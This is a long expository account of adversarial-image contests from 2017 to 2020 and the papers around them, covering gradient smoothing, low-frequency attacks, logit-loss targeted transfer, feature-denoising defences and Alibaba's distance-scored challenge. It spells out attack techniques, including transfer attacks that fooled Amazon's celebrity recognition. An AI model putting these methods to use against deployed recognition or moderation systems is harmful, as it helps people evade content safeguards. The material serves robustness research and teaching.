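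Smoothing added almost nothing to the resizing attack against JPEG compression, but about 25 points against the guided denoiser. A kernel that favoured small shifts did better than one that weighted all shifts equally. Success against defended models stopped rising once the kernel reached 15 × 15. For attacks on normally trained classifiers, the group used a 7 × 7 kernel and reported better results in most cases than without smoothing.

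TSAIL had competed in CAAD, but none of the 2019 paper's 39 references is to the contest or to the winners' report, dated 22 November 2018. The thesis chapter on the method does not mention CAAD either. These omissions are not evidence that the group took the idea from the winners, since contestants had smoothed gradients as early as 2017 and the derivation starts from shifted images rather than smoothing. But a reader of the paper alone would not learn that a contest entry had already won with the same operation.

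### Low frequencies

The second explanation, in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019), does credit the contest. Yash Sharma, one of the CAAD winners, and two colleagues at Borealis AI listed the win among the results that motivated their study.

A perturbation has low frequency if it changes slowly across the image, and high frequency if it flips from one pixel to the next. Smoothing removes the high frequencies. With the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a row of alternating entries +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes zero, and a row of equal entries stays the same. Smoothing also leaves the attacker fewer patterns to search, which might make the search easier whichever patterns remain. The study set out to separate this effect from the effect of low frequency itself.

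The team used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a perturbation of 299 × 299 pixels as a sum of 299 × 299 wave patterns of different frequencies. At each step the attack kept n × n of these patterns (18.3% of them when n = 128), set the others to zero and converted the result back into pixels. The attack took its gradient through this filter, so it optimised only the patterns it kept. The team compared keeping the lowest, middle or highest frequencies, or a random selection.

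The underlying attack was TSAIL's momentum attack, again on the 1,000 practice images. Non-targeted attacks had a budget of 16 and one or ten steps. Targeted attacks had ten steps and a budget of 32, the same as in CAAD. The models attacked were an undefended NASNet and the adversarially trained Inception ResNet V2, alone and behind the preprocessing step of each of the top four defences from 2017.

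Restricting attacks to low frequencies beat the other three choices throughout, so the gain did not come from searching a smaller space. The gain appeared only where defended models were involved. Low-frequency attacks on the adversarially trained classifier needed fewer steps than unrestricted ones, and the preprocessing barely weakened them. They succeeded as often against a classifier protected by the guided denoiser, which had won in 2017, as against the same classifier without it. The restriction weakened white-box attacks on NASNet and did not improve transfer between normally trained classifiers.

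Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found that the 2017 defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The defences had looked strong because the attacks used against them produced mostly high-frequency changes. The researchers left open whether low-frequency robustness is hard to achieve or whether adversarial training had sampled too few low-frequency perturbations.

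Restricting the frequencies only weakened attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. The white-box success rate against an adversarially trained classifier fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4, so the explanation holds for large photographs but not for images in general. Low-frequency perturbations are also easier to see. At ε = 16 the team found them visible whenever n was 128 or less, although people still recognised the subject. CAAD allowed perturbations twice that size and did not penalise visible changes.

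Other work supports this. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, found adversarial examples much denser among low-frequency changes than among changes in general. In *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022), perturbations made on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier had more of their energy in the low frequencies than those made on a normal one.

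### Were ten steps enough?

Both studies followed the contests in using at most ten steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2020) that using so few steps had misled research on targeted attacks. Non-targeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted attacks keep improving for much longer, and earlier papers had usually stopped them at 20 steps or fewer.

The three researchers, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, ran targeted attacks for 300 steps with ε = 16. They tested momentum, smoothing and random resizing separately and together. Combining all three worked best. Resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone barely helped. They suggested that resizing works better because it changes at random from step to step, whereas the smoothing kernel stays fixed.

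They also showed that the number of attack steps can change which loss function works better. One test used sets of surrogate models with architectures similar to the target's. After 20 steps, Po+Trip, a loss function other researchers had designed for targeted attacks, reached the chosen label on 56.8% of images, against 51.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%.

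They proposed dropping the conversion to probabilities and raising the chosen label's logit directly. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to that logit is −(1 − p), where p is the chosen label's probability on the surrogate. Its size is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99. With the logit loss it is always 1, so the attack can keep improving. The shrinking gradient cannot fully explain the logit loss's advantage, because the momentum attack divides out the size of each gradient anyway. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions, because cross-entropy pushes the rival labels down while the logit loss ignores them.

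The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded against DenseNet-121 when the only surrogate was ResNet-50, which has a different architecture. All the attacks combined momentum, smoothing and resizing.

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses look nearly equal after 20 steps, but after 300 the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. The result depends heavily on the models, since the same logit attack reached only 9.4% on Inception V3. The logit attack also made Google's Cloud Vision service return the chosen label, or one close in meaning, for 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy.

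Later groups obtained similar figures. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reran the logit attack five times with the published code and got 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% for the same pair of models. In one set of tests in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), combining the three additions with the logit loss gave 16.3% after ten steps, 66.9% after 100 and 74.9% after 400. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) repeats Zhao and colleagues' point that targeted attacks need many more steps to converge than non-targeted ones.

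More steps do not always help. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) extended a combined attack to 200 steps and found that its success against defended models first rose and then fell. The case against short runs is therefore strong for targeted attacks but does not undermine the ten-step non-targeted results of Dong and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that earlier attempts at targeted transfer had been limited to momentum, but did not list the CAAD winners' report among them. In the winners' 2018 tests of random resizing, success on NASNet was still rising between 500 and 1,000 steps. The winners could not run that many steps in the contest, which allowed one second per image, because even their 300-step attack took about three seconds on the Nvidia P100 that CAAD used.

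### Which account fits the 2018 results

The frequency account best fits the winners' results on defended models. Smoothing helped them most against the guided denoiser, which does not move pixels around, so resistance to small shifts does not obviously explain the gain. A denoiser that removes mainly high-frequency noise would let a smooth perturbation through, and the winners' surrogates included two of the denoiser's four classifiers. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found the same in a similar case, where the attacker had the classifier but not the preprocessing in front of it. They also found that low-frequency attacks need fewer steps, which explains why smoothing suited a contest with a tight time limit.

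The account does not explain why smoothing raised targeted success to nearly 30% on NASNet, which had no defence and was not a surrogate. The 2019 study, by contrast, found no gain in transfer between normally trained classifiers. The translation account does not settle the matter either, because Dong and colleagues tested only non-targeted attacks, and Zhao and colleagues found that smoothing alone did little for targeted ones.

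The most likely reason for the conflict is the choice of surrogates. Four of the winners' five were adversarially trained, so their attack used defended models even when the target was NASNet. The winners also had twice the budget that Zhao and colleagues allowed. When that group removed the budget limit, the perturbations began to look like the chosen class, and they concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that different models, and people, recognise. Adversarially trained surrogates, a large budget and smoothing may all push an attack towards such features. The winners had hoped for something close to this, but they did not publish the experiment that would test it, which is to repeat their ten-step attack with only normally trained surrogates.

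*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that the choice of surrogate also mattered, since random resizing could reduce how well attacks transferred from robust models. The winners saw no such loss in their own tests on NASNet.

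## GeekPwn 2018 to 2020: the defence track and the live contests

In CAAD's online defence track, teams submitted classifiers, and the organisers tested them on images that the attack entries had altered. In 2018 a defence earned credit for an image only if it correctly labelled all 48 attackers' versions of it. This was harsher than the 2017 scoring, which averaged a defence's accuracy over all the attacks.

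GeekPwn published the ranking in its press release. The prizes matched those in the attack tracks. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning entry and gives the scores.

| Place | Team | Images labelled correctly against all 48 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FAIR & JHU | 50.6% |
| 2 | TSAIL | 40.8% |
| 3 | ysharma1126 | under 10% |
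| 4 | dlight | under 10% |
| 5 | Kunlin | under 10% |

There were more than 20 entries, and many scored below 1%, partly because of the scoring rule. If a defence labels 95% of images correctly under each of 48 attacks, and its mistakes are independent from one attack to the next, it labels only 0.95⁴⁸ of the images, about 8.5%, correctly under all 48. Real mistakes overlap because some images are vulnerable to any attack, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 95%.

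Xie and colleagues applied the new rule to the guided denoiser, TSAIL's winning defence of 2017, which had averaged 95.3% accuracy under the old rule. Against the five best attacks of 2017, with the perturbation budget raised to 32, its accuracy was 0.04%. The two most effective attacks were iwiwi's transformation network and toshi-k's attack with a smoothed gradient. Without them, accuracy was still only 13.4%.

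### Denoising inside the network

The winners, from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, included Cihang Xie, whose random resizing defence had come second in 2017, and Kaiming He, best known for ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers. Facebook had a practical interest in the problem. Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness* gives the example of people who alter images that break Facebook's rules so that its detection tools miss them.

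An image classifier turns a picture into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps of photographs with those of their adversarial copies and found that the copies' maps had high values where the photograph showed nothing relevant. In one case, changing each pixel value by at most 16 made a network label a digital clock as a space heater. The budget limits only the changes to the pixels, and the resulting changes to the features grow from layer to layer.

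In 2017, TSAIL had responded to the same growth in the disturbance by cleaning the pixels before they reached the classifier. Xie and colleagues instead put the cleaning between the classifier's layers. They described the disturbance as noise because it looked like noise. They could not measure it reliably, because adding a cleaning step and retraining the network changes the size of all the features, so the evidence for the idea was only visual until the accuracy tests.

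Each denoising block takes the features x at one layer and works in two stages. First it replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j, a method called non-local means:

yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f is larger when the features at the two positions are alike. Dividing by C(x), the sum of the weights, makes them add up to one. In the version that worked best,

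f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d)

where θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels, meaning the number of values at each position. This is the same calculation as self-attention in the transformer networks that translate text. In the second stage the block multiplies the average by a learned matrix W and adds the original features back:

zᵢ = xᵢ + W · yᵢ

An invented example for one channel shows how the block affects noise. Positions A, B and C show plain background and have the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, where the 0.9 is noise. Position D shows part of the object and has the value 3.0. The exponent in f is 2 between any two background positions, including a position and itself, and −1 between background and object. For A, the three background positions then have weights of about 0.33 each and D has 0.02, so the weighted average is 0.44. An unweighted average would be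 1.05, because D would count as much as each background position.

If W is 1, the block returns 0.9 + 0.44 = 1.34 for A and 0.1 + 0.44 = 0.54 for B. A was nine times as large as B before the block and is about two and a half times as large afterwards, so the noise is still there but stands out less.

Averaging can blur features that the classifier needs. Adding x back preserves them, and training sets W to balance removing noise against keeping those features. The team also tried three filters that need less computation than non-local means, each applied over 3 × 3 squares of positions. These were a plain average, a median, and a bilateral filter, which weights nearby positions by similarity.

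### Thirty attack steps for every training step

The networks containing these blocks went through adversarial training on an unusually large scale. For each batch, the program chose a random wrong label for every image and ran PGD towards it for 30 steps of size 1, with a budget of 16. In 80% of batches the attack started from a random point within the budget, and in the rest it started from the original image. The program then updated the network's weights once, using only the altered images.

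Training with 30 attack steps for each update takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. The team trained on 128 Nvidia V100 graphics cards, each processing 32 images at a time, and went through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images 110 times. A 152-layer ResNet without denoising blocks took about 52 hours. A single card would have needed about nine months.

Adversarial training reduced the 152-layer network's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images to 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

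### White-box results as the attack lengthens

For the white-box tests, Xie and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 16 against 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They again aimed each attack at a random wrong label, but counted the defence as successful whenever the model predicted the correct label. The attacker could compute gradients through the denoising blocks.

After ten attack steps, the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks labelled 55.7% of the images correctly. The previous best result under this test was 27.9%, for adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its altered copy. Accuracy fell to 45.5% after 100 steps and 42.6% after 2,000, with little change between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The team knew of no earlier attacks this long on ImageNet.

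Ranking networks by their scores against short attacks can also give the wrong order. The contest entry, a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block, scored 56.0% after ten attack steps, slightly ahead of the ResNet-152. After 100 steps it scored 40.4%, five points behind.

### How much the blocks added

The next table compares two versions of ResNet-152 with the same adversarial training. The black-box column shows results under the all-or-nothing rule against the five best attacks of 2017, with a budget of 32.

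| Network | White-box, 10 steps | White-box, 2,000 steps | Five black-box attacks | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% | 62.3% |
| With four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% | 65.3% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the winners' lead over earlier work. After ten attack steps, the network without any blocks was 24.6 points ahead of adversarial logit pairing, and the blocks added 3.2. The 24.6-point gap also reflects a different network and different code, so it does not isolate the effect of the training.

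The blocks raised accuracy by about three points in every column, including the one for unaltered images, so some of their benefit may be better classification in general rather than resistance to attacks. After 2,000 attack steps, the network with blocks kept 65% of its accuracy on unaltered images, and the one without kept 63%. In networks with ordinary training, the blocks made no difference to accuracy on unaltered images, so any benefit depends on adversarial training.

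To check that the gain did not come only from making the network bigger, Xie and colleagues added four blocks without the averaging step, leaving only the learned matrix and the original features. These empty blocks raised black-box accuracy from 43.1% to 44.1%, while non-local means without θ and φ, which has the same number of parameters, reached 46.2%. The 3 × 3 filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the empty blocks, but every kind of filter beat the empty blocks in the white-box tests.

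Averaging was not enough either. When the team removed W, accuracy after ten steps was 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. When they removed the step that adds the original features back, the network failed to train.

With a denoising block after every residual block, the network's black-box score was 49.5%, 6.4 points higher than without denoising blocks. If the blocks added as much in the contest, the winning entry would have scored about 44% without them and still beaten TSAIL's 40.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the team did not enter a version without the blocks. The team also repeated training runs only for networks trained without adversarial examples, so it is unknown how much scores vary between runs with adversarial training.

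### An attack that accepts any wrong label

The white-box tests had the attacker aim for a random wrong label, which makes a defence look stronger than it would if any wrong label counted. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random wrong label is usually far from the true one. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a digital clock the logits 9 for "digital clock", 8 for "stopwatch" and 2 for "space heater". An attacker who accepts any wrong label has to close a gap of 1, while an attacker who draws "space heater" has to close a gap of 7. Extra attack steps do not fully make up for this difference. The training attacks had also aimed at random labels, so the test resembled the training.

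A group at DeepMind and Google soon tried the easier aim. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the published denoising network and its plain counterpart with the same budget of 16. Their untargeted attack maximises the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true one:

max over δ of fₛ(x + δ) − fₜ(x + δ)

Here f gives the logits, t is the true class and s is the wrong class with the highest logit at each step, so the target can change during the attack. Both networks fell below 8% accuracy. Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 images, and their loss and procedure also differed from PGD on random labels, but a drop this large most likely comes from the change of target.

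Gradient masking probably matters less here. It can arise when the training attacks take too few steps, which leaves the loss surface uneven. Qin and colleagues measured the unevenness as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y) − δᵀ∇J(x, y)|

On CIFAR-10, the gap was around 10 for networks trained on attacks of one or two steps and around 0.1 for those trained on four or more. Xie and colleagues had used 30 steps, so their network's gradients were probably sound and the attacker only needed the right objective.

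The contest score of 50.6% is still a fair measure of resistance to attacks computed on other networks, which is what CAAD tested. It does not apply to an attacker who has access to the network itself. A budget of 16 is also very large for a white-box test on ImageNet. The main result of Qin and colleagues, 47% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack, is for a budget of 4.

### Keeping two bits of each colour value

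Few teams could afford 128 graphics cards. Sharma and colleagues built their third-placed defence from five public adversarially trained classifiers and a filter that needed no training. The filter keeps only the two most significant of the eight binary digits (bits) that encode each colour value from 0 to 255, so every value becomes 0, 64, 128 or 192. The team knew the perturbation budget would be 32 and reasoned that keeping two bits "will remove the perturbation".

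Keeping only two bits can enlarge an attacker's change. It sorts the values into four bins, each 64 wide: 0 to 63, 64 to 127, 128 to 191 and 192 to 255. A value of 100 is in the second bin and becomes 64. If the attacker adds 32, the value is 132, which is in the third bin and becomes 128. The classifier therefore receives a change of 64, twice the attacker's.

In the two middle bins, adding 32 moves half of the values into the next bin, and subtracting 32 moves the other half into the previous one. In either case, half of the values change by 64 after filtering and the rest do not change, so the average change is still 32. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose the direction for each pixel and push any value from 32 to 223, three quarters of the scale, across a boundary. Wider bins would reduce the share of values that cross but could not bring it to zero, because a value at the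 edge of a bin crosses with a change of 1.

The filter did help against some attacks in the team's tests on the 1,000 practice images. The table shows the share of images that each version labelled correctly.

| Attack | Random pixel removal | Two bits | Two bits + noise | Two bits + noise + "jigsaw puzzle" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 89.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| One gradient step on one surrogate | 53.8% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
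| Momentum, eight surrogates | 39.2% | 39.6% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| The team's own transformation network | 33.3% | 2.0% | 23.8% | 42.0% |

The first column shows an alternative that the team tested but did not submit because its accuracy on unaltered images was too low. It randomly resized the image, deleted a tenth of the pixels, filled the gaps by smoothing, and passed the result to two classifiers.

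Against the momentum attack, two bits scored about ten points higher than the 2017 winner had in the same tests. The filter probably disturbed the fine detail of the perturbation without removing it. The team hoped random noise would break up the pattern in the perturbation. The noise raised accuracy against the team's own transformation network from 2.0% to 23.8%, but lowered it by about four points on unaltered images and ten under the one-step attack.

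The last change was a rule to counter the transformation network, which usually caused images to be labelled "jigsaw puzzle". Whenever that label ranked first, the defence gave the second most probable one instead. Accuracy against the transformation network rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, and the other results in the table did not change. The rule makes the defence mislabel genuine photographs of jigsaw puzzles, but they are only one class in a thousand.

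Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that this gain was possible only because they had "perfect knowledge of the submitted adversary". Their attack was one of the 48 in the contest, so under all-or-nothing scoring a defence that could not survive it would have scored close to zero. The defence's rule may also have helped against any other entrants who used iwiwi's network, but it would not have stopped an attack that led to any other label. The entry scored under 10% in the contest, after reaching 42% or more against each attack in the team's tests, so those separate tests were a poor guide to surviving 48 attacks at once.

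### The live contest in Las Vegas

GeekPwn borrowed the format of CAAD's live contests from "capture the flag", a kind of hacking contest in which teams attack and defend at the same time. The first took place in August 2018 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers planned six rounds. In each, a team would receive a photograph it had not seen before and alter it so that a rival's classifier gave it a label the judges had chosen. Every classifier also had to pass an accuracy test, without which a team could have defended itself perfectly by giving every image the same label.

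The attacks were targeted, and the teams had no information about their rivals' models. According to an article on Alibaba Cloud's site (2018), they could not even observe how a rival's classifier responded to an input. Such attacks had hardly transferred in 2017. TSAIL said in the article that it attacked several common networks together, including Inception V4, ResNet and DenseNet, and added momentum.

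The same article outlines two TSAIL training methods for resisting adversarial examples. One trains the classifier to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, so that an uneven spread indicates an altered image. It replaces the usual label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with a reversed label that is 0 for the true class and 1/(L − 1) for each of the other L − 1 classes. The trained network gives the true class the lowest score, and flipping the signs of all its scores makes it a classifier again.

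To check an image, the defender leaves out the most probable class, rescales the other probabilities to add up to one, and computes their entropy, which is highest when they are equal. In an invented example with four classes, a normal photograph of a panda gets 0.7 for "panda" and 0.1 for each other class. The three remaining probabilities are equal, so their entropy is 1.10. An altered copy gets 0.5 for "gibbon", 0.45 for "panda", and 0.03 and 0.02 for the others. The last three rescale to 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.39. A defender who rejects images with an entropy below, say, 0.8 would accept the normal photograph and reject the altered copy.

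The other method moves the classes apart. It fixes a centre for each class in the space of the network's last hidden layer, as far from the other centres as possible, and trains the network to place images near the centre of their class. With three classes, the centres would form an equilateral triangle. An attacker then has to move an image farther in that space to change its class. Neither method has a reported result from the contest.

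TSAIL won in Las Vegas, ahead of NorthWestSec and a team called YYZZ. KEEN published the ranking in a press release without the number of successful attacks, so readers cannot tell whether TSAIL won through its attacks or its defence.

### Shanghai and the Schwarzenegger photograph

The second live contest took place in Shanghai on 24 October 2018. According to GeekPwn's press release, a team called IYSWIM won after two stages, ahead of OWLET and TSAIL. Blade, USTC-ALIBABA and RNG received special mentions. IYSWIM consisted of Cihang Xie and Yuxin Wu, who had also worked on the winning defence in the online contest.

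The audience saw the team IYSWIM attack Amazon's celebrity recognition service. The team altered a photograph of the event's host, Jiang Changjian, who also presented the television programme *The Brain*, and the service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. GeekPwn credited the team's victory to this result.

Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, a news report from the following day, lists three tasks: making AI systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, accept missiles as safe objects, and identify Jiang as Schwarzenegger. Only IYSWIM completed all three, and it broke Amazon's system within 20 minutes, while the other five teams failed in about 90 attempts. The report says IYSWIM had six members, but GeekPwn's figure of two is more believable because it names them.

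Wu told Yicai Global that he found open-source code for FaceNet online and trained with it before the contest. Google's FaceNet method converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and photographs of the same person give similar lists. With such a network, an attacker can alter one person's photograph until its list is close to another person's, then try the altered photograph on a service whose network is hidden. IYSWIM's attack was therefore probably a transfer attack that used a face network as the surrogate.

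The demonstration showed that a transfer attack could succeed against a service sold to the public, but not how often, since it involved only one photograph and one celebrity. Neither account states how far the team changed the pixels. The later test by Zhao and colleagues of 100 images on Google's Cloud Vision service gives a better indication of the success rate.

### GeekPwn in 2019

The next event took place in Shanghai on 24 October 2019. GeekPwn (2019) advertised an initial prize pool of $800,000 on the ticket page, but this covered every contest at the event, most of which did not involve image classifiers. In one contest, which GeekPwn ran with Tencent, contestants tried to break into a simulated cloud computing service. In another, they searched a room for hidden cameras.

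CAAD had grown to three contests, according to Huanqiu (2019), a promotional article from before the event. One was the image contest between teams, another was for audio that speech recognition systems would misunderstand, and in the third contestants tried to make a real person "invisible" to a camera. The third is harder than altering a file because the attacker cannot set each pixel directly, and the trick has to keep working as the person moves and the light changes.

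## Alibaba's contests on product photos, faces, text and object detection, 2019 to 2020

GeekPwn's contests set a fixed limit on perturbation size and counted how often each attack succeeded. In 2019 Alibaba scored attackers partly on how little they changed each image, which favoured a different kind of attack. A later contest involved attacking object detectors, programs that find and label the objects in a picture.

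### The contest on product photographs

Three Alibaba employees organised the IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge. Yuan He worked on content moderation in the security department, Hui Xue led a team of more than 50 engineers and scientists who built AI for that department, and Yiting Wang ran the Tianchi platform. Alibaba wrote that deep learning had spread from social networks to online shopping, and that such systems were a "lucrative target". The company planned the contest for 15 February to 31 May and gave the year as 2018, evidently a mistake for 2019.

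Alibaba had promised 110,000 product photographs for training, but Zhang, Jung and Liang (2019) reported about 11,000 in *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components*. They may have dropped a zero, because they measured accuracy on 5,000 validation images, which would be nearly half of a set that small. The test set had 550 images, or five per category if the organisers spread them evenly.

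Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) report in *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* that entrants received three models and knew that two of them would also be used to evaluate the attacks. Entrants could therefore compute exact gradients for those two, but had to rely on transfer for any evaluation model they did not have.

### A score that charged for every change

Wu and colleagues, a team from Purdue University in the United States, won the targeted track and published the scoring rule. The organisers ran every altered image through each evaluation model and gave it a distance D:

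D = 64 if the attack failed on that model

D = the average over all pixels of √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²) if it succeeded

ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values. If an attacker changes a pixel from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200), its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The final score was the average of D over all images and models, and the lowest score won.

Under this rule, larger changes to an image worsen a successful attack's score. A one-step attack with ε = 32, the limit in CAAD, changes nearly every colour value by 32, which gives each pixel a distance of 32√3, or 55.4. Even if it fooled every model, such an attack would score only 8.6 points better than submitting the original photographs.

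If an attack succeeds on a share p of its attempts, and its successful images have an average distance d, its score is

64 − p · (64 − d)

Suppose one attack moves every value by 16, for a distance of 27.7, and succeeds 90% of the time. Another has an average distance of 10 and succeeds 75% of the time. In a contest with a budget of 16, the first attack wins by 15 percentage points. Under Alibaba's rule, where a lower score is better, the second wins with 23.5 against 31.3. Even if the first attack never failed, it would score 27.7 and still lose.

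Larger changes could still improve the score if they raised the success rate enough. If the second attacker doubled the distance to 20, the success rate would have to rise from 75% to above 92%. Contestants therefore had to estimate how much extra change they needed to fool a hidden model that they could not test directly.

The rule also affected which parts of the image to change. Suppose an attacker needs to raise the loss by 30 and can change two colour values in different pixels. Each unit of change raises the loss by 3 for the first value and by 1 for the second.

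| What the attacker minimises | Change to the first value | Change to the second value | Sum of the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Average pixel distance (Alibaba's rule) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three choices raise the loss by 30, to a first approximation. Alibaba's rule favours putting the whole change into the most sensitive pixels. In practice, attackers spread the change over a region, because the approximation becomes less accurate as a pixel's value changes more, and no value can go below 0 or above 255.

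An earlier contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*, also gave attackers better scores for smaller perturbations, but it let them query the target model up to 1,000 times per image. Other researchers had developed a method for that contest that adjusts the size of the perturbation at each step according to the label the model currently gives, and Wu and colleagues took ideas from it.

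### The winning targeted attack

Wu and colleagues called their attack EPGD, for efficient projected gradient descent on an ensemble. They started from the momentum attack's way of combining surrogates, a weighted average of logits, and changed how the attack chose its weights and step sizes. Each step is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − η · (m · g) / ‖m · g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the loss for the chosen label, η is the step size and m is a mask. The mask is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the length of the whole gradient, instead of taking its sign, means that sensitive pixels move further than insensitive ones. The published listing defines the loss as the chosen label's probability, and subtracting that gradient would lower the probability, so the team's code presumably used the cross-entropy loss.

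After every step, the program checks which surrogates the image already fools. It gives those a weight of zero and splits the weight equally among the others. If the image fools ResNet-50 but not VGG-16, the next step follows VGG-16's gradient alone. Wu and colleagues had found that with fixed weights, the attack sometimes got stuck before it fooled one of the models. FatFingers in 2017 and RNG in 2018 had similarly skipped surrogates whose loss was already small.

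The step size shrinks as the attack gets closer to success:

η = η_max − (η_max − η_min) · p / 0.5

Here p is the weighted average probability of the chosen label, capped at 0.5. With η_min = 1 and η_max = 100, the step size is about 80 when the chosen label has a probability of 0.1, about 21 at 0.4, and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The attack takes large steps at first and then small ones, so it does not go far past the point where the label changes. It stops as soon as the image fools every surrogate.

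The rules allowed 25 minutes for 550 images, or 2.7 seconds each, compared with one second in CAAD. The team used the time in stages:

1. Take up to 50 steps against Inception V3, which the team had trained itself, without touching a border of 50 pixels.
2. Start from the resulting image and take up to 40 steps against ResNet-50 and VGG-16 together, with a border of 30 pixels and a largest step of 100.
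3. If the image still does not fool both, go back to the image from stage 1, open the whole picture to changes and allow steps of up to 300. If that fails, allow 600.

Easy images thus received small perturbations, and only difficult images received large ones. A 50-pixel border on every side of a 299 × 299 image leaves 44% of the pixels open to change, and a 30-pixel border leaves 64%. For non-targeted attacks, the team found that a grid of scattered 7 × 7 squares worked better than one continuous region.

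The rules required submitted images to contain whole numbers, so Wu and colleagues rounded each value towards the original. If the original value was 100, they rounded 102.7 to 102, where ordinary rounding would give 103. Changes of less than one unit disappeared. Rounding this way lowered the distance and did best of the three methods they tried.

Because the attack stopped early, an image could also barely cross the boundary and then cross back when the organisers resized it for their models. TensorFlow, the software library that ran the evaluation models, resized images differently from the image library in the organisers' examples. The team therefore checked every intermediate image after rounding it and resizing it with the organisers' library.

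Wu and colleagues recorded the score as they improved the entry:

| Version | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| PGD, two surrogates, in PyTorch | 41.64 |
| The same, in TensorFlow | 41.00 |
| EPGD instead of PGD | 39.82 |
| With the additional tricks | 38.62 |
| With a third surrogate | 34.98 |

The new weights and step sizes improved the score by 1.18 points, about as much as the tricks did. The third surrogate model improved it by 3.64 points, more than half of the total gain. It probably helped most on models the team had no access to, because each failure there carried a 64-point penalty. Changing the software library improved the score by 0.64 points, about half as much as the new algorithm did.

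A score of 34.98 means that the winning attack succeeded on at least 45% of its attempts, counting each image on each model as one attempt. If its successful images had an average distance of 10, the success rate was 54%. So targeted attacks remained hard even when attackers knew some of the models and had no fixed budget.

The same code came only 23rd in the non-targeted track. Wu and colleagues did not explain the gap. A likely reason is that non-targeted attacks transfer more easily, so entries that pushed images somewhat past the decision boundary could do better against the hidden models, while EPGD stopped as soon as it fooled its surrogates.

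### The defence track

Defenders scored zero for each image they labelled wrongly and the size of the perturbation for each one they labelled correctly. The organisers averaged these scores over all images and attacks, and the highest average won. A correct label on an unaltered photograph also scored zero, because its perturbation was zero. If one attack changed an image by 5 and another changed it by 30, a defence that withstood only the first would score 2.5, and one that withstood only the second would score 15.

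CAAD's all-or-nothing rule had penalised defenders for a single failure, but Alibaba's rule let them make up for failures on some images, and for some lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, by doing better against large perturbations. The winner scored 20.13. A defence's score cannot exceed the average size of the attacks, so the test attacks must have changed each pixel by at least that much on average, which is equivalent to moving all three colour values by 11.6.

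Zhang and colleagues, of Xidian University, came fifth with 19.75. Their defence removes the fine detail of an image before a ResNet-18 classifies it. It splits the image into waves with the discrete Fourier transform, a relative of the cosine transform, keeps only the low frequencies and converts the result back to pixels:

x ← F⁻¹(M · F(x))

F is the transform, and M is 1 for waves whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both at most r and 0 for all others.

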